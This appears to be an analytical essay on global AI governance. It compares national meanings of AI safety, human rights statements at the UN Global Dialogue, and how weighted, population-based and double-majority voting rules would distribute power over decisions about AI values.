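Britain founded an AI Safety Institute that same year. It was renamed the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit, as CSIS notes. The government said the institute would focus on the most serious risks, such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute still works on the loss of human control, which it warned Burnham about in November 2026.

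In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. As in Britain, the work changed less than the language used to describe it, and the center continued to test models for dangerous capabilities.

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. A 2024 technical standard for *anquan* obliges chatbot providers to test their models' political answers. Its first group of risks is content that violates core socialist values, including incitement to subvert state power.

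Officials in London and Washington would probably say that helping someone write a petition has nothing to do with AI safety, but in Beijing it could be a straightforward safety question.

The three governments' meanings overlap. All three would consider a model unsafe if it helped terrorists make a nerve agent or if its operators could not switch it off. Since 2024 the OECD principles have also recommended having ways to override, repair or decommission systems that risk undue harm. An interpreter would therefore have some agreement to rely on for dangers of this kind. The meanings diverge when the danger is to the government rather than the public.

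A government can also formally adhere to principles it no longer accepts. Under the OECD principles, developers should respect values that include diversity, fairness and social justice, and since 2024 they should also address misinformation. Trump's order on federal purchases treats diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma, and Vance attacked the policing of "so-called misinformation" in his Paris speech. The United States still adheres to the OECD principles, but its adherence now seems to reveal little about American policy.

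The joint texts give almost no guidance on how to rank their principles. The OECD describes its principles as complementary and wants readers to consider them as a whole. That is reasonable, but it doesn't settle which principle should take priority when two conflict. Enforcement varies even more. The EU's AI Act bans some kinds of social scoring, and a company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to 7% of its worldwide turnover. A UNESCO member that practises social scoring breaks a commitment but faces no fine.

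### Human rights in the Geneva statements

In *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholars Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns compare what delegations told the Global Dialogue in July. They found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statements of Japan, Türkiye, a group of countries that promotes AI capacity-building, or the Group of 77 and China. The EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly based their approach on international human rights law. The scholars conclude that jurisdictions evidently disagree about the need for a global approach based on human rights.

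The Group of 77 and the European Union emphasise different principles. The Group of 77 (2026) asked for infrastructure, finance, technology transfer and "full respect for national sovereignty". In the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a Commission official put individuals, with their "dignity, rights, freedoms and well-being", at the centre. At an earlier informal session of the Dialogue, the EU called the common commitment to international law and human rights online the "common minimum base" (*EU Statement*).

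But the conclusion goes further than the evidence. Uruguay's delegation delivered both the Group of 77's statement, which left out human rights, and its own, which was based on them. A statement for so large a bloc can contain only what all its members will tolerate, and a few objections may be enough to keep a phrase out. Japan signed the Paris statement, which refers to "human rights based" AI, and Türkiye is a member of the OECD. Kenya belongs to both the Group of 77 and the Freedom Online Coalition, an alliance of 41 countries. The coalition wants AI governance "firmly anchored in international human rights law", according to Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI*.

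The Group of 77 did call respect for international law and safeguards against discrimination essential, and international law includes human rights treaties. Its members had also accepted the Dialogue's mandate, which includes respect for human rights among its themes, as the United Nations programme shows.

The omission is therefore weak evidence that these governments reject human rights in principle. It is better evidence of their priorities, because a delegation with a few minutes to speak raises what it wants most.

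### Access and development as common ground

The Group of 77 most wanted access to AI and the capacity to build and govern it, and called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". South Centre, a research organisation of developing countries, uses the same phrase in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) and warns of dependence on foreign systems, some trained on developing countries' own data. China's ambassador spoke on "bridging AI divides", according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”* (2026). The EU also wanted AI to be "widely accessible". Ayalew and his co-authors think access is the only recurring theme that fits the UN's mandate and could lead to commitments.

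There is a good case for starting with access, because countries can agree on it without first changing their politics. Kenya and China, for example, can both want more computing power in Nairobi while disagreeing about what Kenyans should be able to ask an AI. Progress on access is also fairly easy to check. The Group of 77 proposed judging the Dialogue by whether more developing countries gain access to knowledge, infrastructure, finance, technology and partnerships.

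Governments disagree about what access to AI means. The Group of 77 wants technology transfer, new financing and room for its members to set their own policies. At the Delhi summit, according to Brookings, the United States emphasized exports of American chips, cloud services and models, which partners could use to build "sovereign" capabilities. For a government such as Kenya's, buying these products would cost more than receiving technology through a transfer.

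There is some evidence that governments care more about capacity-building than other groups do. The Dialogue's organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions, and IT-Online reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first. Most of the other groups, which included companies, academics, campaigners and engineers, put safety first. These respondents chose to write to the UN, so they are a poor sample of humanity. Still, anyone who treats governments' shared priority as the world's has to explain why the other groups' priorities differed.

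A larger problem is that deciding who gets AI doesn't settle what AI should serve, which is what an alignment target specifies. If the Group of 77 got everything on its list, a Kenyan user would have a fast, cheap model in her own language, but somebody would still have to decide whether it helps her with the petition.

Access need not compete with human rights. Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI*, point out that Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. They also cite the UN's 1986 Declaration on the Right to Development, which has strong support in poorer countries but has always been more contested. The United States cast the only vote against it. The Group of 77 could have presented much of its list as a claim under Article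 27, which would have made it harder for the EU to treat finance as separate from rights.

### The Universal Declaration as a ready-made text

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights would be the obvious choice if governments wanted an existing text to interpret. The General Assembly adopted it in December 1948 by 48 votes to none. The Soviet Union, five other communist members, Saudi Arabia and South Africa abstained, and two members were absent. Two later treaties turned most of it into binding law, and more than 170 states have joined each. Of the two leading AI powers, China has ratified only the treaty on economic, social and cultural rights and the United States only the one on civil and political rights, so each is bound by about half of what the Declaration covers.

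The Universal Declaration of Human Rights comes closer to settling the petition case than any of the AI texts. Articles 19 and 20 protect free expression and peaceful association. Article 29 allows limits, but only by law and for purposes such as public order "in a democratic society". A rule that models must refuse all help with lawful petitions would be hard to defend under those articles. The drafters also considered an article on the right of petition. On the day it adopted the Declaration, the General Assembly passed a separate resolution that called this right an essential human right but decided to take no action on it for the time being.

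Anthropic has already used the Declaration to train models. Its 2023 constitution was a list of principles, some adapted from the Declaration's articles and others from sources such as Apple's terms of service. In training, the model used these principles to criticise and rewrite its own answers, and an AI judge then used them to choose between pairs of answers. One principle was to choose the response that most supported freedom, equality and a sense of brotherhood. Anthropic considered the Declaration one of the most representative sources it could find. But Anthropic also selected the articles and reworded them as instructions, so a company was still interpreting the text that states had supplied.

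The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 explains at length how Claude should think and act, including how it should use its own judgement to weigh considerations such as privacy, political freedom and the rule of law. This approach may well produce better answers, but it also weakens the link to a text that governments had agreed on.

### Is it Western?

Critics of the Declaration object that Western countries imposed their values on everyone else. In 1948 most of Africa and much of Asia were under colonial rule and had no vote, and the 48 states that voted in favour are only a quarter of today's UN membership. The objection is weak on authorship, because P. C. Chang of China and Charles Malik of Lebanon were among the main drafters, and Hansa Mehta of India got "all men" changed to "all human beings". In 1993, long after decolonisation, 171 states reaffirmed the Declaration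 by consensus in Vienna.

The objection is stronger if it concerns what people believe. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, cite estimates that about 30% of adults worldwide think a child needs physical punishment to be raised properly, and that 67 countries criminalise consensual same-sex relations, which majorities there often reject. Human rights bodies oppose both the physical punishment of children and the criminalisation of same-sex relations. A model that followed human rights law would therefore override the views of hundreds of millions of people, regardless of which treaties their governments had signed.

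Kazeev and Phan accept that consequence for their proposal, a fixed minimum of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness for every model. They answer the charge of Western bias by arguing that where a standard came from matters less than whether it can be checked against something other than opinion, as accuracy can be checked against reality. This argument works fairly well for accuracy but less well for human rights, because no measurement can show that a petitioner's freedom should outweigh a minister's idea of order. Defenders of the Declaration have to argue for that directly or rely on states having accepted the document.

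Models trained mostly in rich countries may distort the Declaration in a way that developing countries would mind. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, wrote 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, covering 24 of the Declaration's articles, and translated them into eight languages. Another model scored the answers of eleven models from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it). The eleven models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights more readily than limits on civil and political ones. They also endorsed restrictions more often in Chinese and Hindi than in English. For GPT-3.5, an old model, the average score was 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi.

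Machine translation may account for some of the variation, and most of the models are dated. But the scenarios were the same in every language. If newer models behave similarly, an Indian who asks in Hindi gets answers that support the Declaration's rights less strongly than one who asks in English.

### Is it too vague?

A different complaint is that the Declaration is too general to guide a machine. Thais, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs*, reply in effect that the law built on it is much more definite. Treaties set out obligations, and UN committees and courts have spent decades applying them. Most alignment research asks what people prefer, whereas human rights law lays down what governments must do. (It addresses companies mainly through non-binding guidance, which is a real gap where AI developers are concerned.)

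HumRightsBench tests whether models can reason with human rights law. Its pilot covers only the right to water. In one scenario, residents of an invented settlement walk for hours to contaminated water sources while the state spends its budget on industrial projects. The model has to identify the kind of failure, pick the legal rule that applies, rank several rules by authority and relevance, and propose remedies.

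Overall accuracy in May 2026 was 58% for Gemini 3, 54% for GPT-5, 51% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 34% for Qwen 3.5-9B, a small open model. The best score was 77% for picking the right rule but only 24% for ranking rules, partly because the scoring was very strict. Stronger models have come out since, so these figures are a poor guide to what AI can do now.

The human results are more informative about the law. Practising human rights experts reviewed the questions, and their approval averaged 91% for questions about which rule applies but 63% for questions about ranking. Two people then judged whether 40 of the models' answers covered the expected remedies. They agreed on pass or fail hardly more often than chance (a kappa of 0.02, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), though their finer scores were moderately correlated. The sample is small, and three of the nine scenarios received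 no expert ratings.

If the pattern holds, the charge of vagueness is about half right. Human rights law seems fairly definite about which right is at stake, but much less definite about which rule takes priority and how to respond to a violation. In the petition case, a developer could learn from it that free expression is involved and that a blanket refusal is suspect, but it might not settle what the model should do when a local law forbids the petition.

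### Giving governments the same cases

Governments could find out how far they agree with a simple survey. Before the New York talks in May 2027, the co-chairs could send every government the same fifty requests and ask which ones an AI model should help with. The list might include a petition, a recipe for a nerve agent, medical advice in Tigrinya and a joke about a president. Each government would answer independently. Most would probably agree on the nerve agent and the medical advice. If the states that signed up to "human rights based" AI in Paris agreed with each other on the petition more than other states did, the phrase would have some shared meaning that an interpreter could use. It would not if China and France, which both signed, gave opposite answers.

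Researchers could give the same fifty cases to human rights lawyers in those countries. If lawyers from Kenya, China and the United States agreed with each other much more than their governments did, human rights law would be a better source of values for AI than the diplomats who negotiate over AI, and there would be a case for letting judges interpret that law. If the lawyers disagreed in the same ways as their governments, adding human rights to the next declaration would barely change how models behave.

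## One vote per state or votes by population

If governments answered the same fifty cases differently, the result could depend on how their answers were counted. In the General Assembly, Tuvalu has one vote for about 9,800 people and India has one vote for more than 1.4 billion, so a Tuvaluan has about 146,500 times the weight of an Indian. Giving each government as many votes as its country has people would make individuals more nearly equal, but it would leave Tuvalu with roughly one vote in 820,000.

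### How small states got an equal vote

The idea of sovereign equality is much older than the UN. In 1758 the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel argued that a small republic is as sovereign as the largest kingdom, just as a dwarf is as much a man as a giant. If no state has a right to command another, none has an obvious claim to extra votes. Article 18 of the UN Charter applied this principle in 1945 by giving each member state one vote in the General Assembly.

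The great powers also had less principled reasons for accepting one vote per state. Lopez-Claros and colleagues follow Grenville Clark, an American lawyer who wanted a stronger UN, in arguing that the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China could accept equal votes because the Assembly would mainly advise, while the Security Council would hold the real power. They add that the rule may have been meant to weaken the Assembly, since nobody would give much authority to a body that counted votes this way.

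The milder version of this explanation is more convincing. Stalin first wanted a seat for each of the sixteen Soviet republics and eventually settled for extra seats for Ukraine and Belarus, which he would hardly have sought if Assembly votes were worthless. The United States also benefited from the rule, because for roughly the first decade it and its allies in Europe and Latin America held more than half the votes.

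As decolonisation proceeded, equal votes came to benefit former colonies, which could use them to act together against their former rulers. Africa had four members in 1945 and 42 by 1969, and the new states used their numbers to press the remaining colonial powers to set dates for independence. In December 1960 the Assembly voted 89 to none to call for an end to colonialism, with nine abstentions, including Britain, France and Portugal.

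### What an equal vote protects

Large countries such as China and the United States can influence how AI develops through their companies, chips, armies and markets, even if they lose a vote at the UN. Tuvalu cannot, so its vote is one of the few things that give a larger government a reason to listen to it. On this argument, equal votes partly make up for unequal power outside the UN and do not imply that Tuvaluans matter more than Indians.

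The argument is good, but one vote per state protects small states rather than small peoples. Nauru has a vote for fewer than 12,000 people, while some 30 million Kurds, spread over four countries, have none of their own. The rule also favors rich Europe, so it does not only protect the weak. The European Union's 27 members have 14% of the Assembly's votes and under 6% of the world's people. India has more than three times the EU's population and one vote.

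Equal votes also protect small states only while the Assembly's decisions carry little weight. In *Revitalizing the United Nations*, the American geographer Schwartzberg (2004) argues that the Assembly can only recommend because its votes bear no relation to the distribution of power in the world, and large states will not let small ones bind them. He therefore proposes basing votes on population and other factors, and argues that small states would be better off with 38% of the votes in a powerful Assembly than with 83% in a powerless one.

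That explanation is plausible but incomplete. The founders kept the Assembly weak in 1945 even though Washington could usually expect to win votes there, so the great powers evidently disliked binding majorities in general. Schwartzberg's warning still applies to AI, because a government that tolerates equal votes on a statement of values might well reject them if the Assembly could choose what developers train their models to serve.

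### The arithmetic of 193 members

The UN's population estimates for mid-2023 show how much countries' shares of the vote differ from their shares of the world's population. The table ranks the 193 members by population and gives each group's share of the world's 8.09 billion people.

| Group of members | What it could do | People | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest 65 | Block a two-thirds decision under equal votes | 76 million | 0.9% |
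| Smallest 97 | Win a simple majority under equal votes | 278 million | 3.4% |
| Smallest 129 | Win a two-thirds majority under equal votes | 703 million | 8.7% |
| Largest 2 | Block a two-thirds decision under population votes | 2.86 billion | 35.4% |
| Largest 7 | Win a simple majority under population votes | 4.17 billion | 51.6% |
| Largest 17 | Win a two-thirds majority under population votes | 5.40 billion | 66.7% |

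Critics of the Assembly have made the first part of this calculation before. *Main Points of Professor Joseph Schwartzberg’s Transforming the United Nations System*, Oughton's summary of Schwartzberg's 2013 book, gives 8% of the world's population for the 129 smallest members and under 1% for the 65 smallest. The 129 together paid about 1.3% of the UN's budget. The newer population figures are close to these, with a small rise for the 129. Rounding may explain part of the rise, but the populations of Chad and Somalia, both among the 129, have also been growing quickly while China's has begun to shrink.

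The figure for a simple majority matters more for AI than the two-thirds figure critics usually quote, because a resolution on how chatbots should treat their users would probably need only more than half the votes. The 97 smallest members could pass it, and together they have slightly fewer people than Indonesia. The 37 members with populations under a million have 37 votes in total, for about as many people as Belgium.

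The arithmetic shows what the rule permits, but defenders of equal votes can fairly reply that no vote has ever split the Assembly neatly by size. Small countries disagree with each other as much as large ones do. Saint Kitts and Nevis and Liechtenstein, for example, both have fewer than 50,000 people, but one is a Caribbean member of the Group of 77 and the other is a rich Alpine monarchy.

### Present and voting

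The Assembly counts only members "present and voting", which excludes states that abstain or are absent. Its rules require a majority of members to be present for a decision. If exactly 97 attended and all voted, 49 votes would be enough for a simple majority. The 49 smallest members have about 30 million people in total, fewer than Madagascar.

A recent vote on AI shows how much the treatment of abstentions can matter. On 25 November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, where every UN member can discuss economic questions, approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the draft affirms the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI in development. The 79 supporters were 58% of those voting for or against but only 41% of the UN's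 members. The draft would have failed if abstentions had counted as votes cast.

Some states abstained or objected because of funding or procedure, not hostility to the UN. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second Global Dialogue. Ireland, speaking for the EU, objected that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence another UN process before the real discussions had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Cuba, by contrast, said developing countries needed a real role in setting the rules.

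A count by population might well have given the draft a larger majority. EconoTimes reports that the United States, Britain, the EU, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Paraguay, Switzerland and Norway voted against it. If all 27 EU members voted together, these countries cast 36 of the 57 votes against but have only 13% of the world's people. India and China each have more people than all 36 combined. The article does not report how either voted, so the size of the difference is unknown, but one vote per state probably helped the rich countries that opposed the draft.

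It is harder to work out how many people were represented in the vote that appointed the Scientific Panel. The United States and Paraguay each had one vote, although the United States has fifty times as many people. The United Nations named the two states that opposed the appointment and the two that abstained, which together contain 4.9% of humanity, but not the 117 supporters or the 72 members that cast no vote. The supporters could have represented anywhere from 6% of the world's people, if the 72 non-voting members were the most populous of the unnamed states, to about 93%, if they were the least populous.

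The low end is unrealistic. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that anyone had asked for a vote, so China almost certainly voted in favour. Its vote alone raises the minimum to nearly a quarter of humanity. The true figure is probably much higher, but a tally of 117 to 2 does not by itself show that governments representing most of the world's people supported the Panel.

### Counting people through their governments

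A rule that lets 3.4% of humanity outvote the rest is hard to defend for anyone who believes that every person matters equally. Schwartzberg adds that giving each state one vote affects who sits in other bodies. By 2003, Mauritius, with 1.2 million people, had spent four years on the Security Council, the same as Indonesia, with 211 million. If a UN body decided what AI models should serve, giving the two countries an equal say would be just as hard to justify to Indonesians.

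Voting purely by population would be equally awkward. Seven governments (India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil) could decide everything that needs a simple majority, however the other 186 members voted. China alone would outweigh the 153 smallest members combined. India and China together could block any decision that required two thirds, which would give them something close to a joint veto.

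The case for equal votes is strongest where large states have disputes with smaller neighbours, as several of those seven governments do. Bhutan, with under 800,000 people, lies between India and China. The fact that both neighbours had voted for a rule on military AI would be a poor reason to tell the Bhutanese it was fair.

A government that cast one vote per inhabitant would also cast the votes of people who disagree with it. The party that leads India's government won about 37% of the national vote in 2024. Under population voting, India's delegate would still cast more than 1.4 billion votes the same way, including those of hundreds of millions of people who voted for someone else. China's delegate would cast nearly as many for people who have never had a choice of government, including Tibetans and Uyghurs. One vote per state hides minorities too, but population voting would also give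 a government an extra vote for each person whose views it ignores.

Suppose every government votes as most of its people wish. Under population voting, a proposal could pass with the support of just over a quarter of humanity, if barely half the people supported it in countries that contain barely half the world's population. Under equal votes, it could pass with the support of 1.7%, if it had bare majorities in the 97 smallest members, which together form a majority of the UN. Both systems can fall well short of majority rule, but population voting comes much closer. Neither figure applies where governments don't follow their people's wishes.

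A population rule would also require deciding which government votes for which people. Portugal would once have claimed the votes of its African colonies, and Beijing would today claim Taiwan's. Governments would also have reason to dispute population counts. Nigeria, which would have the sixth-largest vote, last held a census in 2006.

These objections apply when governments cast votes weighted by population. They are much weaker against an elected world assembly, where members from the same country could disagree with each other. Many people who find equal votes for states indefensible want such an assembly. Giving the Chinese government 1.4 billion votes in the meantime would be a strange step towards it, because one government would cast them all.

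### Which AI questions suit which count

Whether to count votes by state or by population depends on what the vote is about. If researchers lost control of a very powerful AI system, or someone used a model to help design a pandemic, each person in India would have as much to lose as each person in Tuvalu. On Christiano's principle that those with more at stake should have more power, India should have more power because it has more people at risk, so counting people makes sense for deciding how much of such a risk to accept.

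Equal votes are better than population voting for questions about language and culture. A majority of the world's people has no good reason to decide how an AI tutor should teach Icelandic children about their own history. Iceland has fewer than 400,000 people, who could never protect themselves under population voting. But equal votes among states work well only for cultures that have a state. Telugu has more than 80 million native speakers in India but no government of its own at the UN, so they depend on the Indian government to raise their concerns. Leaving such choices to the communities concerned would be safer than putting them to either kind of vote.

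Some decisions need to take account of both states and population. If Guterres's proposed Global Fund for AI went ahead, its members would have to decide how to divide the money. Even the smallest country needs a few trained officials and some basic infrastructure, which supports an equal minimum for each, since a purely proportional division would leave Nauru too little to hire anybody. The rest should be divided by population, because the cost of giving people access to AI rises with their number, and an equal division of the whole fund would give Nauru as much as Nigeria.

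Neither voting system helps petitioners, because both give the votes to the governments they want to petition. Voting by population would be worse in one respect, because a large state that suppressed petitions would cast votes on behalf of everyone it had stopped from petitioning. With one vote per state, small states could band together against it, but their governments don't always welcome petitions either.

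### Recounting old votes

Political scientists have records of how each state has voted in the General Assembly since 1946. They could recount those votes by population and see how often the result changes. It may rarely change, because most resolutions that reach a vote pass easily, and the choice of rule would then matter less than both sides suppose. For AI, the November vote on the Russian draft would be a good first vote to recount, because the margin was narrow and many governments abstained.

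Researchers would also need to know whether disagreements about AI are mainly between countries or within them. They could survey large samples of people in India, China, Nigeria and a few small states, using the same questions. If nearly everyone in each country wanted the same thing on, say, the language of AI tutors, a government could cast its people's votes as a block without distorting their views much, and the choice between equal and population votes would matter. But if Indians were about as divided over petitions as humanity is, changing the weight of India's vote would not make it reflect their views any more accurately.

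## Weighted and double-majority voting rules

Most proposals for changing how the UN votes fall somewhere between one vote per state and one vote per inhabitant. Some would give large states more votes than small ones, but fewer per inhabitant. Others would count every vote twice, usually once by state and once by population, and require a majority in both counts. Under these compromises, a state's number of votes can be a poor guide to its influence.

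### Votes and voting power

Suppose an AI council has three members. Kenya has one vote, China and the United States have three each, and a proposal needs four of the seven votes to pass. Any two members can pass a proposal against the third, so Kenya's support is worth as much as China's, even though Kenya has only a third as many votes.

Voting power measures how often a member's vote would change the result. For each member of this council, the other two can vote in four ways: both yes, both no, or split in either direction. Kenya, China and the United States each decide the result in the two cases where the other two disagree. If the council raises the threshold from four votes to five, Kenya keeps its vote but loses all its power, because China and the United States can still pass a proposal together, but neither can pass one with only Kenya's help. O'Neill and Peleg (2000), in *Reconciling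 Power and Equality in International Organizations*, use the same numbers to warn against confusing votes with power.

Governments have mistakenly adopted a weighted voting rule under which one member's vote could never change the result. When six countries founded the European Economic Community in 1958, Luxembourg got one of the 17 votes in its council of ministers, and the others got two or four each. Proposals from the Community's executive, the Commission, needed 12 votes to pass. The other five countries' votes always added up to an even number, never 11, so for fifteen years Luxembourg's vote could not affect whether these proposals passed.

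Extra votes can even reduce the power of the state that receives them. O'Neill and Peleg imagine five members with 12, 16, 16, 16 and 40 votes, where 51 are enough to win. The smallest can join the largest and win with 52. If the organisation tries to help small members by sharing a quarter of the votes equally and the rest in the original proportions, the totals become 14, 17, 17, 17 and 35. The smallest and largest then have only 49 together, and no other coalition needs the smallest member to win. Such a loss of power is unlikely among 193 states because there are so many possible coalitions. In a body that large, power is roughly proportional to votes unless the threshold is very high or one member has a very large share.

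### The Penrose rule

In 1946 Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and geneticist, worked out how many votes each state should have if every person in the world is to have equal influence. He meant his rule for the General Assembly, according to Machover (2007), in *Penrose's Square-Root Rule and the EU Council of Ministers*, and hoped that the UN would grow into a kind of federal world government. The reasoning, which Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2012), in *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations*, also set out, goes as follows:

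1. A citizen can change an international decision only by first changing her own country's vote. Her country's vote must then change the joint result.
2. In a national yes-or-no vote, hers matters only if everyone else splits exactly in half.
3. If all *n* voters decide independently, as if each were tossing a fair coin, the chance of an exact split is about √(2/π*n*). It falls with the square root of the population. In a country four times as large, each person's chance is half as big, not a quarter.
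4. To make up for this, the larger country needs twice the power in the joint vote, not four times. In general, a state's power should be proportional to the square root of its population.

If everyone in each country voted, a Tuvaluan would have about one chance in 124 of deciding Tuvalu's position, and an Indian would have about one chance in 47,500 of deciding India's. The Indian's chance is 383 times smaller, so to make up for this India should have about 383 times Tuvalu's power, although it has about 146,500 times as many people.

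By Penrose's measure, giving each state one vote makes a Tuvaluan 383 times as influential as an Indian. Allocating votes in proportion to population creates an equally large inequality in the Indian's favour, because a state's votes then grow faster with population than each citizen's chance of deciding how they are cast shrinks.

The square-root rule is about voting power, so setting votes by the square root of population works only if each state's power closely follows its share of the votes. Wojciech Słomczyński and Karol Życzkowski found a threshold for passing decisions at which it does. Machover gives this threshold as 61.6% of the votes for the EU's 27 members, and the same formula gives about 55% for the UN's 193.

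### Real voters are not coins

If all 1.4 billion Indians voted in a referendum by tossing a coin, the margin would typically be about 30,000 votes. We would expect a real margin to be much larger, because people in the same country read the same news, live under the same government and change their minds together.

Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the assumption behind Penrose's formula on election results. If it were true, the winner's percentage margin should be half as wide in a state with four times as many voters. In American presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, it was only about a fifth narrower. The effect was similarly weak in elections to the US Congress and state legislatures, and in European national elections. Large places are therefore much less likely to have a tied vote than the formula implies, and a person's chance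 of deciding the result falls almost in proportion to population. The paper concludes that giving countries votes in proportion to population is "basically fair", and that using the square root of population would be unfair to people in large countries.

Kurz and colleagues reach a more conditional answer. In their model, square-root votes give everyone equal influence if people's opinions are independent, while votes by population do so if people agree enough with their compatriots and disagree enough with foreigners. Even without a survey of opinion on AI, there is reason to doubt the coin model, because a little agreement is enough to upset it in a population as large as a country's. Chance alone would move a vote by about half a percentage point in Tuvalu, the UN member with the fewest people, and by hardly more than a thousandth of a point in India. A scandal that shifted opinion across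 either country by one point would matter more.

Square-root voting has two further problems that are specific to the UN. First, the EU's 27 members would together have about 11% of the votes and India just under 5%, although the EU has less than a third of India's population. Penrose's reasoning requires the 27 to vote independently, but at the UN they often vote together. Second, no Chinese citizen can decide how China votes, so no number of votes for China's government would give Chinese people equal influence.

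I think the Penrose rule is therefore a respectable compromise between counting states and counting people, but the case for calling it the formula for equal influence is weak.

### Schwartzberg's three-part formula

Joseph Schwartzberg, who argued that the Assembly's equal votes keep it weak, proposed an openly political compromise. An article of his that the World Federalist Movement – Canada published gives the formula as:

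W = (P + C + M) / 3

W is a state's percentage of all votes. P is its percentage of the population of all members, C is its percentage of the money that members actually paid into the UN's regular budget over the past five years, and M is its percentage of the membership, which is 1/193, or 0.518%, for every state. He expected populous poor countries to favor P, rich ones C and small ones M. As a precedent within the UN, Manno (1966), in *Selective Weighted Voting in the UN General Assembly*, notes that the Assembly decided in 1962 to use population, contributions and membership to work out how many staff posts each state should get.

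The published weights are badly out of date. Science for Peace's *Rational Scheme for a Reformed UN Security Council* lists the four largest from Schwartzberg's 2004 monograph, and the table compares them with newly calculated ones. The new calculation uses the dues for 2025–2027 from the UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024). Its population figures are mostly the 2026 ones given by JIRCAS, a Japanese research centre, and the world total in INED's *All countries*.

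| State | Share of people (P) | Share of UN dues (C) | Weight now | Weight in 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 17.0% | 20.0% | 12.5% | 7.7% |
| United States | 4.2% | 22.0% | 8.9% | 9.1% |
| India | 17.8% | 1.1% | 6.5% | 6.0% |
| Japan | 1.5% | 6.9% | 3.0% | 7.3% |
| Tuvalu | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.17% | not listed |

Under Schwartzberg's plan, China's voting weight would now exceed that of the United States, which it did not in 2004, even though China's share of world population has fallen. China's dues were about 2% of the UN budget in 2004 and passed 20% for the first time in 2025 (The Japan Times, 2024). Japan's weight has fallen by more than half. Any state with a weight of at least 4% would have had its own seat on a reformed Security Council, so Japan would have qualified in 2004 but would not today. Tuvalu would have a third of its current vote share, and India would have about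 37 times as many votes as Tuvalu.

These figures are based on what states owe, but Schwartzberg's C counts what they pay. Reuters' *US pays $725 million to UN, easing its debt dispute* (2026) reports that the United States still owed the regular budget $1.312 billion in September 2026, after paying $725 million. If all of that debt dated from the past five years and every other state had paid in full, the American weight would drop from 8.9% to roughly 6.8%.

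O'Neill and Peleg object to any formula of this kind because they regard a state's contribution and its equal status as different sorts of claim that should not be added into a single number. Giving each factor a third of the weight is certainly arbitrary. More than four fifths of the American weight comes from money, and a state with a small population can make up for it by contributing more. Counting states and people separately is a simpler way to require support from many of both.

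### The European Union's double majority

The EU has used a double majority since 2014. When ministers from the 27 governments vote in its Council, most proposals need the support of at least 55% of the states, or 15, which together must contain at least 65% of the EU's people. States with more than 35% of the population can block a proposal only if there are at least four of them. Without that condition, Germany, France and Italy could block almost any proposal by themselves, because they have about 47% of the population.

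At the UN, a double-majority rule of 55% of members and 65% of the world's people would require 107 states with a combined population of about 5.4 billion. The 97 smallest members, which can pass a resolution under equal votes, would have far too few people, and the seven largest, which could pass one under votes by population, would be far too few states. If every government voted as most of its people wished, any proposal that passed would have the support of at least 32.5% of humanity, compared with a minimum of 1.7% under equal votes and about a quarter under votes by population.

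India and China would come close to blocking a decision by themselves. Together they have 34.8% of the world's people, down from 35.4% in 2023, so the other 191 states would just reach the required 65%. Counting Taiwan's 23 million people as China's would raise the pair's share to 35.1% and leave the other states short of 65%. Even then, India and China would need two more states, of any size, to block.

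Schwartzberg later suggested a similar rule for the Assembly, under which a resolution could become binding if it won the usual two thirds of the members voting and those members had at least half the world's population. He thought the Assembly could adopt this rule without amending the Charter, but that is doubtful because the Charter lets the Assembly do little more than recommend, and a body can't normally enlarge its own powers by passing a resolution. Science for Peace describes an older and stricter plan, Richard Hudson's "Binding Triad", which would require a resolution's supporters to include two thirds of the states, two thirds of the population and two thirds of world output.

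### Counting money

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, gives members votes mainly according to their quotas. A quota is a country's financial stake in the Fund and roughly follows the size of its economy. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes, China about 6% and India less than 3%. Each member also gets the same number of basic votes. O'Neill and Peleg report that their share of all votes fell from 11% in 1946 to about 2% by 2000, because quotas grew and the number of basic votes per member did not. A later reform raised that share to about 5.5%.

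A simple majority decides most questions at the IMF, but changing the quotas takes 85% of the votes, and amending the Fund's founding articles takes the same 85% plus the approval of three fifths of the members. The United States is the only member with more than 15% of the votes, so it is the only one that can block either change by itself. Members raised the threshold from 80% in the 1970s to preserve this veto, because the American share was about to fall below a fifth.

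The Bretton Woods Project's *Bridging the democratic deficit* (2007) proposed that every IMF decision require both a majority of member countries and a majority of quota votes. Because developing countries make up most of the membership, they could then block a decision together, though they still could not pass one without rich countries.

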